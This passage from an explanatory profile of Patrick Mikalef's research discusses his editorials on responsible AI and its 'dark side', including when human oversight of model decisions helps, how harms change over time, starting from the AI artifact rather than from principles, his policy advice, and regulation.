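The energy study complicates the call for human oversight, however. An engineer at Company A told Papagiannidis and colleagues that performance often gets much worse when operators can change the model's decisions. Overseeing routine decisions can therefore worsen performance. Oversight makes most sense where the overseer has information that the model lacks, or where a systematic error would do serious harm.

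The second assumption is that researchers already know what the dark side consists of, such as bias, stress or loss of privacy. The editors argue that almost any topic in AI can be a source of harm, and that people overlook some harms because they don't fit these familiar labels. This is true, but if almost any topic can have a dark side, the concept no longer helps researchers decide where to look.

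The third is that harm stays the same over time. Conboy had earlier studied the role of time in data analytics. In one of the editorial's examples, an AI system is slightly biased against a minority in promotion decisions. Someone who loses a promotion in the last year or two of a 30-year career loses fairly little. Someone who loses one in the first year may also miss the training that later jobs require, and may lose the career altogether. A test that counts unfair decisions would treat the two cases as equal. Similarly, whether it is ethical to use AI in diagnosis depends partly on how long the surgeon spends checking its advice and whether she is at the start or the end of a 24-hour shift.

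The editors ask researchers to test for fairness in every study of a new AI application, even if the study is mainly about something else. This would add little work to most studies and would reveal problems that specialists in bias never see.

### The 2025 editorial

In 2022, the editors had already complained that the principles of responsible AI were too abstract to give practitioners much guidance. In *Responsible AI starts with the artifact* (2025), Mikalef, Conboy, Alexander Benlian and Monideepa Tarafdar go further and challenge the usual concept of responsible AI. In this field, an artifact is something people have built, in this case the AI system.

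According to online reading notes on the editorial, also titled *Responsible AI Starts with the Artifact*, most work on responsible AI starts from principles and then tries to make systems conform to them. But today's AI systems are hard to interpret, they learn, and they act with some autonomy, which conflicts with some of the principles. For instance, a system that nobody understands is hard to make transparent, and one that acts by itself makes it harder to say who is accountable. The editorial therefore argues that researchers should start from the features of the particular system, which may predict, generate content or act as an agent.

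For a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, transparency could mean giving the main reasons for a refusal. For an agent that books travel and spends money, a record of its actions and a way to stop it may be more useful. The developers of either system couldn't work out what to build from a rule that simply demands "transparency".

An objection in the reading notes is that the choice between principles and artifacts may be a false one. The features of a system don't determine what is acceptable. An engineer may establish that a diagnostic model changes as it learns from new patients, but whether a hospital should use it depends on principles about how much risk patients should bear and who should decide.

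A defender of the editorial could reply that the dispute is about where to begin. Principles would still set the goals, and the system's features would determine which goals conflict and what meeting them involves. This position is sensible, but it is closer to existing practice than the editorial's title suggests. The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied began with legal requirements, and its developers then worked out what each one meant for their products.

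The claim of conflict also needs some qualification. Researchers can make a system partly understandable, and Mikalef has continued to publish on explainable AI, including a 2026 article on financial decisions. That work would have little point if AI systems had to remain inscrutable. It is more accurate to say that transparency is harder to achieve in some systems than in others.

*Responsible AI*, an editorial in the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems*, defines responsible AI as a human practice and rejects the idea of a special category of systems that can take on responsibilities. People remain responsible for AI and its consequences. This is compatible with starting from the artifact, as long as "starting" refers to what people examine and not to who is responsible for the result.

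Mikalef and his co-editors argue a position in their editorial and offer no evidence that a team that starts from the system catches more problems than one that starts from principles. A study could test this by giving two groups of developers the same flawed system, one group with a list of principles and the other with questions about how the system learns and acts, and comparing which flaws each group finds.

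### Advice and outreach

Mikalef has also written for governments. He wrote *Competences and governance practices for artificial intelligence in the public sector* with Rony Medaglia and Luca Tangi, and the European Commission published it in 2024. The title refers to both skills and governance, which fits his view that an organization needs capable people as well as good technology.

Mikalef reviewed a decade of research on the business value of big data for Tillväxtanalys, a Swedish government agency that analyses growth policy. In the agency's *Interview with Professor, Patrick Mikalef*, he says the main lesson is that value comes from the organization, not the technology. He recommends incentives for small and medium-sized firms and lagging industries, closer cooperation with universities, and financial support so that firms can experiment at less risk. He also wants firms to learn what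 data they already have and to discuss sharing it with their business partners.

The evidence for the incentives is weaker than the evidence for the main lesson. Mikalef is surprised that no studies compare different countries' policies. Such comparisons would show which incentives work. His municipal results are another reason for caution, since subsidies may lead firms to adopt a technology without making it useful to them.

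Some of his outreach is about ethics in daily practice. According to SINTEF, his 2025 talk on ethical risks drew on ENACT, a project on assessing such risks. A colleague's SINTEF page also lists a presentation of the project at an open breakfast meeting on ethical AI on 16 January 2024. In an ethical risk assessment, an organization works out whom a system could harm, how badly, and what to change as a result. This is one way to turn general principles into decisions about a particular system.

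Three other pieces on Mikalef's SINTEF page, two of them in Romanian, concern an AI system meant to open up factory work to deaf and hard-of-hearing people. One title says the system "could" give people with hearing loss access to industrial jobs, while another says it is already helping them to work. Whether they get these jobs depends on factories adopting the system and hiring them.

### Regulation and loss of control

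In *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and ‘the dark side’ of AI*, Mikalef and his co-editors think laws regulating AI are important for protecting people, but warn that vague ones may lead organizations to break the rules by accident or avoid AI altogether. They want policymakers to find out how the organizations that must comply understand the rules.

The special issue describes a different problem in a Danish health project, which had legal approval to collect data on four diseases. The data then served broader purposes, and the whole system eventually collapsed, including the parts that had been lawful from the start. Clearer wording alone might not have prevented this, because the project changed after approval. Regular checks on how people were using the data would have been more likely to work.

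The same 2022 editorial mentions "loss of control or autonomy over superior AI entities" as one of the concerns behind the debate on principles for AI. The editors don't develop the point, so the remark doesn't show how likely Mikalef thinks such a loss of control is or what he would do to prevent it.
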